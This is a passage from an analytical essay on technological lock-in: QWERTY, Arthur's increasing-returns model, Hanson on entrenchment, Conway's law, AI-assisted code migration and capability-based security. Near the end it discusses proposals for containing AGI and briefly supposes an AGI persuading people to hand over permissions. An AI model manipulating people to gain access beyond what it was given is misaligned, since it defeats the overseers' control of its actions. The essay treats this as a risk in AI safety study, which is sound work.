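|---|---|---|
| R-type buyer | $a_R + r\,n_A$ | $b_R + r\,n_B$ |
| S-type buyer | $a_S + s\,n_A$ | $b_S + s\,n_B$ |

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters, $a$ and $b$ are the values to the first adopter, and $r$ and $s$ measure how much each further adopter adds. At first everyone follows their own taste, so A's lead goes up or down by one at random. But S-types abandon their favourite when

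$$n_A-n_B>\frac{b_S-a_S}{s}$$

After that, every buyer chooses A, and its lead can only grow. The same happens for B if it gets far enough ahead. A random walk will eventually reach one limit or the other, so one technology takes the rest of the market. Someone who knew every buyer's preferences but not the order in which the buyers would arrive couldn't predict which technology it would be.

In Puffert's example, buyers value their favourite technology at 10 and the other at 8, and each adoption adds 0.1 to a technology's value. Once one technology leads by more than 20 adoptions, every later buyer chooses it. If indifferent buyers stick with their favourite, it takes 441 adoptions on average for either technology to get 21 ahead. If that lead is reached at 441 adoptions, the winner has 231 users and the loser 210, so the market would still look evenly divided even though the outcome was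 already decided.

Here, unlike in the urn, one additional adopter of A raises its chance of winning by the same amount, 1/42 or about 2.4 percentage points, at any time before the lead reaches 21. After that, another adopter has no effect. Persuading later buyers to choose the losing technology becomes increasingly expensive. An S-type buyer needs a subsidy of 8 to choose B when A is 100 users ahead, and 98 when A is 1,000 ahead. Arthur warned that if a government used subsidies to keep both technologies in use, a small subsidy would do nothing and a large one might replace one dominant technology with the other.

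This result requires returns that keep increasing. If adoption makes a technology more expensive, as when the best sites for hydroelectric dams run out, buyers turn to whichever option has fallen behind, so the market returns to an even split and an early lead has no lasting effect. If the benefits of adoption level off, both technologies may survive. So before trying to tip an early contest, it is worth checking whether the thirtieth or thousandth user still makes the option more attractive to the next one.

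### The dispute over QWERTY

The keyboard has been the main test of these ideas. According to David, the inventor Christopher Latham Sholes arrived at most of the QWERTY layout by rearranging the keys to stop his machine from jamming. The Remington company finished the layout in 1873, and put all the letters of "TYPE WRITER" in one row so that salesmen could type the name quickly. Sales were poor for years, and at the start of the 1880s the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals soon offered other layouts. One had the letters DHIATENSOR in its home row, and those ten letters can spell over 70 per cent of English words.

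David thinks touch typing decided the contest. It appeared in the late 1880s, and its teachers designed it for Remington's keyboard. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, more typists had a reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn gave more offices a reason to buy the machines. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists couldn't easily retrain, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began offering QWERTY too.

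August Dvorak patented a supposedly better keyboard layout in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work. If that was true, employers had passed up a large profit for decades.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis concluded in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative, and they retold the case in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). The Navy report described 14 typists who became 75 per cent faster after 83 hours of training on Dvorak, and 18 who became 28 per cent faster with more training on QWERTY. But the experimenters compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak typists, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY typists. Averaging the first four tests, by itself, cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost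 half. Dvorak, who owned the keyboard's patent, was the Navy's leading expert on such studies during the war and reportedly ran this one himself.

A later test for the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the US government, favoured QWERTY. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to match their old QWERTY speed on the Dvorak keyboard. They then improved more slowly than ten matched typists who continued to practise on QWERTY. The Library of Congress (2023) records that the agency decided in 1956 to stay with QWERTY. The test is good evidence about whether an office should retrain its staff, but weaker evidence about which layout would suit a beginner, and its groups of ten were small. Ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put Dvorak's advantage at no more than about 2 to 6 per cent.

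Liebowitz and Margolis were less successful against David's account of how QWERTY won. They showed that other keyboards had champion typists too, including one who reached 179 words in a minute on a rival machine in 1889, and inferred that QWERTY must have won on merit. But Puffert notes that they never dealt with David's claim about typing lessons. If many manufacturers had trained typists on their own layouts, QWERTY's lead in trained typists would explain less, but Liebowitz and Margolis offered no evidence that manufacturers did this in the years when it mattered.

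Later work by the economist Neil Kay supports parts of both positions. In *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, Kay (2011) used probability theory and computer searches to test stories about the keyboard's origin, and found strong support for David and Arthur. In *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) argues that QWERTY and foreign versions such as AZERTY were efficient solutions to the problems their designers faced. These conclusions can both be true if QWERTY solved the problems of the 1870s well and stayed in use after those problems had gone.

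### Can a market stay with the worse option?

A choice can be hard to reverse without being a mistake. Arthur mentions that some early clocks had hands that turned anticlockwise, a convention that disappeared after about 1550, and nobody is worse off for it. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish such harmless cases from choices that turn out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen, and from mistakes that people could feasibly have avoided or could still correct. They consider only the last kind a market failure, and doubt that it is common.

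In another of Arthur's examples, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and 0.1 more to each one after that. Technology B starts at 4 but gains 0.3 with each adoption. Every buyer chooses A, and the first 100 receive a total value of 1,495, when B would have given them 1,885. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that a company that owned B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price later. With these numbers, it would have to pay the first 20 buyers a total of 63 to make B worth as much to them as A. If it waited until A had 100 users, it would have to pay about 435, almost seven times as much.

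For this to work, somebody has to own B and know that it will improve. Puffert objects that in typical cases of path dependence, people don't know this early enough. But Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested in the laboratory whether buyers would stay with an inferior product and, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), found no case in which they did. The result suggests that people can escape an inferior product when the better option is obvious and the market is small, though a short experiment can't reproduce a profession with decades of habits.

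Even if Liebowitz and Margolis are right about efficiency, early choices can still last, and their argument mainly limits which ones. Users will abandon an arrangement if they can coordinate and if leaving would save them more than it costs. They may keep a keyboard layout that is 4 per cent slower than the alternative, but probably not one that is half as fast. Their calculation leaves out harm to people outside the market, including people who aren't born yet. So someone who wants to shape a machine society should look for features that greatly affect the outcome but have little effect on the costs of whoever runs the machines.

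Some locked-in arrangements do end. Liebowitz and Margolis point out in Reason that users left DOS for Windows, which ran on the computers they already owned, while switching to Apple's Macintosh would have meant discarding much of that hardware. A compatible successor makes switching easier, and users don't all have to switch at once.

Computers gave rival keyboard layouts the same opportunity, since changing the layout now takes only a software setting. Few people have switched, probably because the gain is small and they would have to relearn how to type. QWERTY survived the change from mechanical to electronic machines because typists already knew it. Machine minds have no such habits, so QWERTY's survival is weak evidence about what they would keep.

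### Acting early without knowing enough

The urn and Arthur's model both explain why it could work to influence systems before they become rigid, as Hanson advises in *Long Legacies And Fights In An Uncaring Universe*. Sun Microsystems apparently tried this deliberately with Java, one of the standards on Hanson's list. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* quotes Eric Schmidt, then Sun's chief technology officer, as saying, "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas". Anyone looking for such openings today will probably face competition from companies that know the same theory.

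Hanson's post also suggests joining a large system, such as a nation or a language, that is slowly winning against smaller ones. In Arthur's model, joining can affect the outcome only while more than one option could still win.

While a technology is new, people could control it, but they don't know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are obvious, control has become "costly and slow", in the words of David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, whom Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He described this problem in 1980, and people now call it the Collingridge dilemma.

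The urn gives a rough way to compare acting early with waiting to learn more. Suppose one colour is better for the world, but at the start nobody knows which. Someone who adds one ball then, with probability q of choosing the better colour, raises that colour's expected final share by (2q − 1)/6. Someone who waits until the urn has 1,000 balls, and by then knows which colour to add, raises it by about 0.0005 with one ball. The early person does just as well if q is only 50.15 per cent.

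That comparison overstates the case for early action, because most new designs never become widely used. If only one in a hundred urns will ever be widely used, and nobody can tell which, q has to be about 65 per cent. A late actor might also have more than one ball to add, if their savings grow while they wait. In Arthur's model the comparison can favour early action instead, since perfect knowledge is useless once the leading technology is far enough ahead.

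Collingridge wanted people to make choices they could correct. Genus and Stirling list some of his suggestions, such as keeping several technologies available, preferring options with low fixed costs when the cost of correcting an error is unknown, and building many small units instead of a few large ones. He was wary of projects with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power stations and the space shuttle. Small units can lose economies of scale, but a mistake costs less and people discover it sooner.

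Someone following Hanson's advice would look for nearly the opposite. To have a lasting influence, they need the system to become rigid after they have shaped it. Collingridge would have seen that as a danger, because an error would last just as long as a good decision. The two aims agree in one case, when an early choice makes later changes easier. A standard that lets users replace one part of a system without replacing the rest could itself be very durable, and its designers wouldn't have to know which parts would turn out to be bad.

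### The case for waiting

Hanson has also given reasons to leave some problems to later generations. In *An Outside View of AI Control* (2017), another post on Overcoming Bias, he imagines a mostly peaceful future in which software does almost all jobs and no single system suddenly leaps ahead of the others. He compares working now on how to control such software with trying, a thousand years ago, to work out how to control complex firms and government agencies. He thinks those early efforts would have been of little use, and that it wasn't too late to start once such organisations existed.

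Hanson gives two reasons. Most improvements in control come after people have seen how real systems misbehave. And when an organisation goes wrong in peacetime, it mainly hurts the people who set it up or take part in it, so they have a motive to fix it. He recommends that anyone worried about AI either save resources until people understand more or improve general institutions of control, which would be useful whatever happens.

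The argument depends on having time to learn. Hanson's forecast of several centuries would have allowed that time, but the actual pace of engineered AI may be too fast. The argument also depends on failures staying local, and Hanson limits it to a scenario in which they mostly do.

Entrenchment is a more general reason to doubt it, as Hanson acknowledges. He writes that improvements become harder to introduce later mainly because design features "often become entrenched", and answers that people can still pay for a large change if control matters enough. But in the example of the 101 firms, the change was worth £30 to each firm after costs, and they still didn't make it. Willingness to pay isn't enough when nobody wants to go first, and it helps even less if the people who would benefit from better control aren't the ones who would have to replace their systems.

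Hanson's historical comparison is also less reassuring than it looks. In the same post, he expects advanced software to keep using variations of law, property rights and constitutions because these are so entrenched. People were shaping law and property long before modern firms existed, so by his own account some very early choices still affect how people control organisations today. Those people influenced the modern firm unknowingly, much as the mine operators near Newcastle chose a gauge that was later used for high-speed trains.

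It can become too late to change a choice, but that doesn't show that anyone could have chosen well in the first place. A medieval lawyer trying to improve the modern corporation would have been guessing. People today know more about machine minds than that lawyer could have known about modern corporations, because they can watch engineered AI at work and study the software around it. They may still be wrong about what a whole society of such machines would need. Waiting to learn more is reasonable for anything that will still be easy to correct in twenty years. The case for acting now is strongest for interfaces and rules that become harder to replace with each new user, especially if a mistake in them would harm people who have no say in whether they are replaced.

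## Why a machine society might inherit the structure of today's software

Many of the interfaces that grow harder to replace with each new user are now parts of software. The structural route depends on some of them lasting until machine minds do most of the work, and Hanson thinks this is fairly likely. He has never put the whole argument in one place, but across several essays it runs roughly as follows:

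1. As machines replace human workers, they move into the same social slots, so jobs, firms and industries keep much of their present shape.
2. Software takes on the shape of the organisations that make it, so today's programs already reflect how people divide up their work.
3. People extend large, interlocking systems and rarely replace them.
4. The structures people choose today will therefore carry forward into a machine society.

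The argument depends most on its third premise, that large software systems persist. They could persist even if machines didn't fit into human roles, and their structure could last just as long if it had arisen by accident rather than from organisations. But if somebody rewrites every large system from scratch every few decades, it hardly matters where the old structure came from.

Some early evidence supports the first premise. According to *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025), people at Google review code from a language model in the same way as any other code. The AI has taken the place of a programmer who proposes changes, and the process around it has changed little. But we would expect this while humans still run the rest of the process, so it is weak evidence about a time when they don't.

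Hanson treats past software as the best guide to a machine society, which may be sensible for forecasting but isn't enough for steering. If programmers in 2150 divided their programs into separate parts because that was the cheapest way to build them, their software would resemble today's whatever anyone chose in 2026. Today's choices can steer the future by the structural route only if they cause the resemblance.

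### Conway's law and its tests

The second premise comes from the programmer Melvin Conway, who argued in 1968 that an organisation designing a system will produce a design that copies its own communication structure. He reasoned that two parts of a system can work together only if their designers have agreed on how the parts connect. The less two teams talk, the fewer connections they can agree on. So a bank whose loans and savings departments hardly speak will probably end up with two programs and one narrow link between them.

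Hanson takes this further in *An Outside View of AI Control* on Overcoming Bias. If programs usually end up with the structure of their makers, the problem a program solves must leave some freedom in how it is structured. He thinks organisations have a stronger need for familiar lines of communication and authority. Even if software does most tasks, those tasks could therefore still be grouped into recognisable jobs, professions, firms and cities.

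MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the Duality between Product and Organizational Architectures*, tested Conway's law by comparing programs that do the same job but come from very different organisations. Some were open-source projects, in which volunteers from many countries and employers write code that anyone can read and change. The others came from small teams who worked closely together, usually at one firm. If Conway was right, the scattered volunteers should have produced programs with more loosely connected parts.

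To measure this, the researchers calculated each program's propagation cost, which is the average share of its files that a change to one file could affect. They began with a matrix M that has a 1 wherever one file calls a function in another. Multiplying M by itself reveals indirect connections, since M² shows chains of two calls, M³ chains of three, and so on. Adding these up gives

$$V=\sum_{n=0}^{N} M^n$$

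where N is the number of files, and the propagation cost is the share of V's entries that aren't zero. In their six-file illustration, file A calls B and C, B calls D, C calls E, and E calls F. A change to F could affect E, C and A as well as F itself. Over all six files, 15 of the 36 entries are above zero, so the propagation cost is 42 per cent.

| Product | Open-source project | Close-knit team |
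|---|---|---|
| Personal finance | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% |
| Word processor | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux 2.1, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% |
| Operating system, similar size | Linux 2.6, 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% |

In all five kinds of software, the close-knit team's product had a propagation cost two to six times that of the open-source product. If the type of organisation made no difference, the open-source product would have the lower figure in all five only about 3 per cent of the time.

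Gnumeric looks like an exception, with a propagation cost about three times that of Linux. The researchers found that one person had made almost 40 per cent of its changes and four people about 70 per cent. For the open-source web server Apache, the top four had made less than 25 per cent. Gnumeric was nominally open source, but a small group did most of the work, which fits Conway's law. The researchers looked for this explanation only after seeing the odd result, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would be.

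The sample is small, and the open-source projects in it were all successful. Firms rarely let outsiders see their code, so the researchers sometimes had to use the first public release of a formerly commercial product. They matched programs by purpose and size without checking that the features were equivalent.

The direction of cause is a bigger problem for Hanson's argument. Volunteers who never meet may create few connections between parts of the code, as Conway would expect. But the founders of open-source projects may also choose a loose structure on purpose, to attract volunteers. Or volunteers may avoid projects whose code is too tangled to join, in which case the software would be shaping the organisation. The data fit all three explanations, and MacCormack and colleagues suspect that more than one is at work. Their comparison does support a premise of the structural route, that software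 with very different structures can do the same task, which leaves room for choice.

*The mirroring hypothesis* (Colfer and Baldwin, 2016) reviewed 142 studies of whether the links between people match the links between the parts they work on, which academics usually call "mirroring". Of the 50 studies that measured it in firms and industries, 70 per cent found strong mirroring, 22 per cent found partial mirroring, and 8 per cent found none. That last group is only four studies, but three of them were about software.

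Mirroring had less support in open collaborative projects, most of which also make software. Ten of 18 studies found no mirroring. In some of these projects, temporary groups worked closely together for brief periods, and in others a few core developers contributed to many parts. Colfer and Baldwin think that digital tools let people coordinate without sharing an office or employer or talking regularly. This doesn't directly contradict the comparison of Linux with Solaris, because loosely connected communities can produce loosely connected programs even if not every link in the code matches a link between two people.

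Firms can also break the pattern deliberately. When open-source developers rejected the Mozilla web browser's code as too complex, a team at Netscape, the company behind the browser, rebuilt the code with the same functions but with parts that depended less on one another.

Colfer and Baldwin explain mirroring as a way to save mental effort, because people solve problems together more easily if they already talk to each other. If that is right, software designed by machine minds should come to reflect how those machines communicate, and they may not need anything like a human department. Conway's law helps to explain how the structure of human organisations got into software, but only the third premise gives a reason to expect it to stay there.

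### "Entrenchit Happens"

Hanson defends that premise in *Entrenchit Happens*. He grants that most artificial systems wear out and people then replace them. Systems with many similar rivals, such as nations, languages and most firms, rise and fall. But some systems that go a long time without rivals keep using one set of practices out of a vast number of possible sets. Living things share a genetic code, and mathematicians keep returning to the same few axioms though they could choose from an astronomical number. Hanson says much the same about the features shared by most legal systems, financial systems and computer languages.

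He thinks these practices last because they are too much trouble to change. He asks why people should expect radically new software to take over soon when few expect that of legal systems or axioms.

One objection is that Hanson chose his examples because they had lasted. Someone else could list practices that once dominated large areas and then disappeared, such as Roman numerals in European accounting, serfdom or the gold standard. Neither list can be used to estimate how often such practices survive, because whoever compiles it already knows which ones lasted. Hanson says that attempts to replace worldwide systems fail far more often than they succeed, but he gives no count.

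His examples also last for different reasons. A mutation that changed the genetic code would alter a great many of an organism's proteins at once and usually kill it, and organisms cannot agree to switch to a new code together. Legislators, by contrast, can rewrite laws whenever they have the votes. A commenter on the post pointed out that mathematicians can often interpret one system of axioms inside another, so work done in the first carries over to the second. Changing axioms may therefore be fairly easy. The commenter thought mathematical concepts and definitions were a better example, since mathematicians have expressed so much of their earlier work in them.

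Programmers can often translate software, so in this respect it is more like mathematics than genetics. How entrenched software is therefore depends largely on how much work it takes to translate.

Another difficulty is that the surviving features are extremely general. Legal systems have kept courts, contracts and property for centuries while changing most of the detailed rules. A machine society might likewise inherit files, passwords and separate programs, yet contain almost nothing that depended on a choice someone made in 2026. A decentralised security mechanism is more specific than property but less specific than a clause in a tax code, so Hanson's comparisons don't show how long it would last.

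### How long software lasts

COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, is the standard example of software that lasts for decades. TechRadar's *COBOL modernization no longer requires years of consultant work* reports that hundreds of billions of lines of it are still in use, including in banks, governments and airlines. Nearly 40 per cent of the world's banks still depend on COBOL systems, according to an OpenAI figure in 24matins' *OpenAI veut aider les banques à tourner la page du COBOL* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in this figure because it wants banks to use its models to replace those systems.

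These figures show that a programming language can last for more than 65 years, but not that individual programs last that long, because people kept writing new COBOL for decades. They also leave out the COBOL that companies have retired, so nobody can use them to estimate the code's yearly chance of survival.

The internet's addressing system is a clearer example, because there is only one and its designers have been trying to replace it for three decades. Version 4 of the Internet Protocol, or IPv4, dates from 1981 and has room for about 4.3 billion addresses. Engineers foresaw that these would run out, and in 1995 they published the first specification of IPv6, a successor with a practically unlimited supply. In 2025, just under half of Google's users connected over IPv6, according to the company's public measurements.

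IPv4 and IPv6 can't communicate directly. A network that moved entirely to IPv6 would lose contact with everyone still using only IPv4, so most networks that adopt IPv6 run both. Network operators also found ways for many devices to share one IPv4 address, which made the shortage less urgent. Each network therefore had to pay for the change before getting most of the benefit, which would come only after others had changed too.

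MacCormack and colleagues write that software products rarely disappear, because each version becomes the base for the next one. Linux and Solaris both drew on Unix, an operating system from the 1960s. But a product can last while people replace nearly everything in it. Twenty years after Linus Torvalds released Linux, other people had written 95 per cent of its code.

### How software decays

Hanson takes a different view of individual programs, arguing in *Why Does Software Rot?* that a system that adapts to one setting tends to become fragile and harder to adapt to another. Programmers have everyday reasons to agree. Fixing one fault in a sufficiently complicated program is likely to cause another. An operating system update can change what old code does, and attackers find weaknesses nobody had thought to guard against.

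The computer scientist Daniel Lemire disagreed, citing Linux, Apache and Java, all of which had become more flexible after years of revision. Hanson answered by distinguishing a system's content, which people can change without disturbing the rest, from its architecture, which they can't. He argued that Lemire's examples grew large because their architecture suited a stable problem and nobody had to change it. When a new problem needs a different architecture, developers usually have to start again. In the 2025 podcast episode *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, Hanson was still arguing that large bodies of code inevitably rot.

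Software can both rot and become entrenched if individual programs die while the general way of writing them continues, much as organisms die and the genetic code persists. But then only choices about general style can be expected to last. A security feature added to one widely used program will outlast that program only if whoever replaces it copies the feature.

Hanson argues in *After Eating It, Software Will Bite The World* that software suppliers in a growing economy can be careless about rot, because new customers will bring in enough money to rewrite everything later. In a shrinking economy, people would be stuck maintaining old code. But he has also estimated that an economy run by machines might double in size every month. By his own reasoning, people or machines in such an economy could keep rewriting software from scratch, so their software would be unlikely to inherit the structure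 of today's.

Some basic computing technologies have already disappeared. Every processor has an instruction set, the basic commands it can carry out, and software has to be prepared for a particular one. Christopher, Crossan and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Set Migration at Warehouse Scale*, name five that have died out: Alpha, MIPS, SPARC, Itanium and VAX. Apple has moved its Macs from one instruction set to another and then to a third. Industries can also be restructured. In all seven industry histories that Colfer and Baldwin classed as descriptive, a new technical architecture with more independent parts displaced the old one, and specialist firms then began competing with the large companies that had made everything themselves.

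### What AI does to the cost of rewriting

The third premise assumes that replacing a large system is too much trouble, but AI has made one part of the work, migrating code, much easier. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes 39 migrations that three developers carried out over a year. A language model generated about 74 per cent of the 595 code changes, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as similar manual migrations.

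Christopher and colleagues analysed a much larger move at Google, to make software written for the x86 instruction set run on Arm processors as well. By October 2025, Google had ported about 30,000 software packages in 38,156 recorded changes. Only about 1 per cent of these were changes to the code itself, although the engineers had expected translating code to be the hard part. Most of the rest were small edits to configuration files. Older automated tools generated 84 per cent of all changes. The researchers also tested an AI agent on 245 past problems in building or testing the software, and it fixed 30 per cent of them. The agent used a 2025 model, and today's models would probably do much better.

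Newer models can also handle old and obscure languages. Smith (2026), in *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test*, reports that OpenAI's latest models mostly passed the company's tests of COBOL migration, though a bank would still have to check that the new program did its arithmetic and applied its business rules exactly as the old one had. Cisco, the networking equipment maker, plans to use AI to replace nearly all its legacy code within two years, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco’s 98% Rewrite* (2026). If Cisco succeeds, that will be strong evidence that replacing even a very large body of software has become practical.

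However, translation can leave the old structure in place. Google's programs do the same things on Arm processors as on x86 and still consist of much the same parts. Thomas (2026), an IBM executive, argues in *Lost in translation* that translating COBOL doesn't reproduce the databases, security systems and transaction software around it. IBM sells the mainframes that much COBOL runs on, so it would benefit if customers believed this. But Manjunath Bhat, a Gartner analyst, makes a similar point in Computer Weekly's *Agentic AI speeds up mainframe modernisation, but human experts remain key*. He says that moving code to another language has little value unless its architecture also changes.

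AI also makes old systems easier to keep. Computer Weekly quotes Michael Vincetic of the IT services company Kyndryl, who says that working out the logic of an old system often used to cost more than rewriting it, and that AI has reversed this. Engineers can use the same tools to document old code, test it and build modern interfaces around it. If maintenance costs fall as fast as replacement costs, some organisations will have less reason to replace their old systems. The migrations measured so far show that AI can help move software onto new foundations, but not that it can redesign large systems on the same scale.

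### Getting many parties to switch

Even when a machine writes the new code, somebody has to accept it. *Hybrid LLM–Deterministic Pipelines for Enterprise-Scale Code Migration at Bloomberg* (Corchero, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two campaigns in which a central team at the financial data company used AI to prepare 2,333 changes to other teams' software. One campaign replaced an in-house tool for building C++ programs, and the other changed how teams package Python programs. The team that owned the code could accept or reject each change.

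| Outcome after at least two months | C++ build tool | Python packaging |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 2,039 | 294 |
| Accepted | 34.2% | 10.5% |
| Rejected | 8.1% | 21.8% |
| No decision | 57.7% | 67.7% |

Corchero and colleagues conclude that producing a change has become much easier than absorbing it. The owners still had to review, test and deploy the new version, and deal with the consequences if it failed. This work wasn't urgent, so many of them didn't do it. The acceptance rate slightly understates the proposals' effect, because in 34 of 51 Python projects where the owners had rejected the proposal, they later made the change themselves.

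Owners were over three times as likely to accept changes in the C++ campaign as in the Python one. The central team could build and test a C++ program before sending the change to its owners, but a Python program might not fail until the owners put it to real use. Better testing may explain only part of the gap, because the campaigns differed in other ways, including that an engineer was helping with the C++ reviews.

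Google had an easier time than Bloomberg because it could approve changes centrally. Early in the move to Arm, the owners of about 5 per cent of packages declined to take part. That fell to 0.6 per cent as they came to trust the process, and in the last phase Google approved the changes for everyone at once. Many of the edits were a single line, which also made them easier to accept than Bloomberg's. Both companies could have ordered their own staff to switch, but nobody can order every network on the internet to do so.

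The earlier example of 101 firms sharing a data format helps to separate the two costs. Each firm earned £1 for every other firm it could exchange data with, or £1.50 with a better format, and switching cost £20. Suppose AI cuts the switching cost to £2. The table gives the number of other firms that must have adopted the new format before the next one gains by doing so:

| | Adopting costs £20 | Adopting costs £2 |
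|---|---|---|
| Firms must give up the old format | 49 | 41 |
| Firms can run both formats | 41 | 5 |

If a firm has to give up the old format to adopt a new one, cheaper rewriting barely helps, because the firm's main loss is contact with everyone who hasn't switched. Even if rewriting were free, the firm would have to wait for 41 others to switch. If firms can run both formats, the cost of adopting the new one matters a great deal, and a small group could start the change. Google took this approach when it made its software run on both kinds of processor. Networks can also run IPv6 alongside IPv4, but after three decades the switch is only about half done, partly because maintaining two systems takes money and effort. AI could make maintaining both much cheaper, so the slow spread of IPv6 may be a poor guide to how long later standards will last.

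Machine minds could also reduce the other burdens of changing software. At Bloomberg, busy people had to find time to review each change. If AI systems on both sides did the testing, reviewing and deployment, and the owners trusted them, most of that delay might disappear. A conflict of interest would be harder to remove. A company that profits from an old interface because its customers can't leave without losing contact with each other has a reason to keep it, however easy it becomes to replace.

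When code is easy to rewrite, some kinds of structure are therefore far more likely to change than others. A company can decide on its own to replace the way its programs check each other's permissions, but it can't change how those programs prove their identity to thousands of other companies without their agreement. The shared rules for proving identity could still be in force after all of those companies have rewritten all their code.

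## Security design, market concentration and agent standards as points of influence

Hanson suggested promoting two things today, decentralised security and low firm concentration. Because the first depends on rules for proving identity and granting permission, those rules are a good test of the structural route. A newer candidate is the protocols that connect AI agents (programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks for someone) to tools and to each other. These protocols didn't exist in 2016, but they fit Hanson's advice to influence a system while it is young.

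### Giving a program only what it needs

On most desktop computers, a program can do nearly anything its user can. A text editor opened to correct one letter could also read the user's tax records and send them to a stranger. The usual remedy is for a central administrator to keep a list of which users may open which files, and for the operating system to check each request against it.

Capability-based security instead lets a program act only on objects for which a person or another program has given it a capability. A capability is an unforgeable reference to one object, such as a file or a network connection, that includes permission to use it. When the user picks a letter from a text editor's menu, the editor receives a capability for that letter only. It can give a spelling checker a read-only capability for the letter without asking an administrator. If it routes that access through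 a small intermediary program, it can withdraw the access later by switching the intermediary off.

Suppose someone uses 50 programs, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance a year of being taken over by an attacker. If every program has all of the user's permissions, the chance that an attacker gets everything within a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. With capabilities, attackers take over programs just as often, but each takeover exposes only what that program had been given access to.

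Mark S. Miller and K. Eric Drexler connected this kind of security to economics in three 1988 papers. *Markets and Computation* begins by observing that societies have spent millennia working out how to coordinate many actors who know different things, a problem computer scientists had faced for only decades. Miller and Drexler proposed that programs should trade with each other. In *Incentive Engineering*, they worked out how auctions and negotiation could allocate processor time and storage through local decisions instead of a central plan. Such a market needs something like property rights, since a program that can take another's storage has no reason to pay for it. Capabilities can provide these rights because they let a program hold, sell or refuse to share access to a resource.

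Miller later applied the idea to AGI in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, written with Peterson and Duettmann. They argue that confining the first AGI wouldn't be enough, because knowledge of how to build others would spread quickly. Only the rules that other computer systems enforce would then limit what an AGI could do, and those rules are no stronger than the security of the computers they run on. They favor having many AGIs that serve different people and check one another over trying to give a single AGI the right goals. Their model is the US Constitution, whose designers tried to prevent tyranny and didn't expect to produce an ideal government.

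Peterson and colleagues argue partly that a mathematical proof of security holds however intelligent the attacker is. They cite seL4, the small core of an operating system, which has such a proof and withstood an organised test attack. But the proof holds only if the hardware works as modelled, and a manufacturer could have hidden a trap door in it. The proof also can't stop an AGI from persuading a person to hand over permissions. Peterson and colleagues find it implausible that people would be that gullible, which seems optimistic given that fraudsters regularly trick people into revealing their passwords.

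Capabilities also don't spread power by themselves. One company could own every computer in the world, run them all with capabilities, and keep the important capabilities for itself. The design lets many parties decide who gets access to what without going through an administrator, but it doesn't determine who owns the machines. Someone who wants a decentralised machine society would have to influence ownership too.

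### Why the safer design has not spread

Computer scientists have known most of the techniques needed for secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s. Peterson and colleagues blame the slow adoption on a multi-trillion-dollar software industry built on foundations that nobody can make secure. They write that a security mechanism is very unlikely to spread if it costs even 3 per cent more than an insecure one. A start-up has more urgent problems than security, and attackers mostly go after bigger targets. By the time the company is big enough to attract them, it can afford to manage the damage without fixing the cause. Even a disastrous attack might not speed adoption, because in an emergency managers prefer methods that everyone else already accepts.

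The three suggest a "genetic takeover", a term from biology for a process in which a new system grows inside an old one, works alongside it and eventually replaces it. Personal computers replaced mainframes this way. Building codes are a gentler example, since owners reinforce old buildings against earthquakes whenever they renovate. Several projects were trying to introduce capabilities this way, including CHERI, which builds them into processors, but none had been widely adopted when the three were writing.

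They were more hopeful about blockchains, which are shared records that many computers maintain together. Insecure software there loses money quickly and visibly, so the software that survives should be robust. But their main example shows how fragile a technical rule can be. After attackers diverted about $60 million from the DAO, a program running on the Ethereum blockchain, Ethereum's community created a new version of the system that undid the theft. Ethereum's principle had been that the code was the law, but participants abandoned it once enough of them wanted their money back.

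Makers of processors, operating systems and browsers decide most of these questions, along with governments and other large customers who can insist on certain features. AI has probably made these decisions easier to influence than they were when Peterson and colleagues wrote, because it makes old software easier to rewrite. It also helps attackers find weaknesses, which makes it riskier to keep an insecure design. But it helps defenders patch those weaknesses too, so companies might use it to keep old designs in use.

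### An arbitrary number that lasted

A small choice in the US elliptic-curve standard of 2000 has been in use ever since. Elliptic curves provide digital signatures, which let anyone check who issued a message or a piece of software. The signer keeps a secret number k and publishes a point kG, which comes from combining a fixed starting point G with itself k times on a curve. Working backwards from kG to k would take an ordinary computer an impractically long time. The signer and the person checking must use the same curve. For P-256, one of the curves in the standard, the equation is

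$$y^2 = x^3 - 3x + b \pmod p$$

where p is a fixed prime number. To get b, the designers took an arbitrary 160-bit number called a seed and ran it through a hash function, which scrambles its input in a repeatable way.

The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without saying where they came from, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). That worried some people, because an agency that secretly knew how to break certain rare curves could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, notes that the suspicion had some basis, since the NSA did insert a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. The best available story was that Jerry Solinas, an NSA employee, had hashed a joke like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" and later forgotten the wording.

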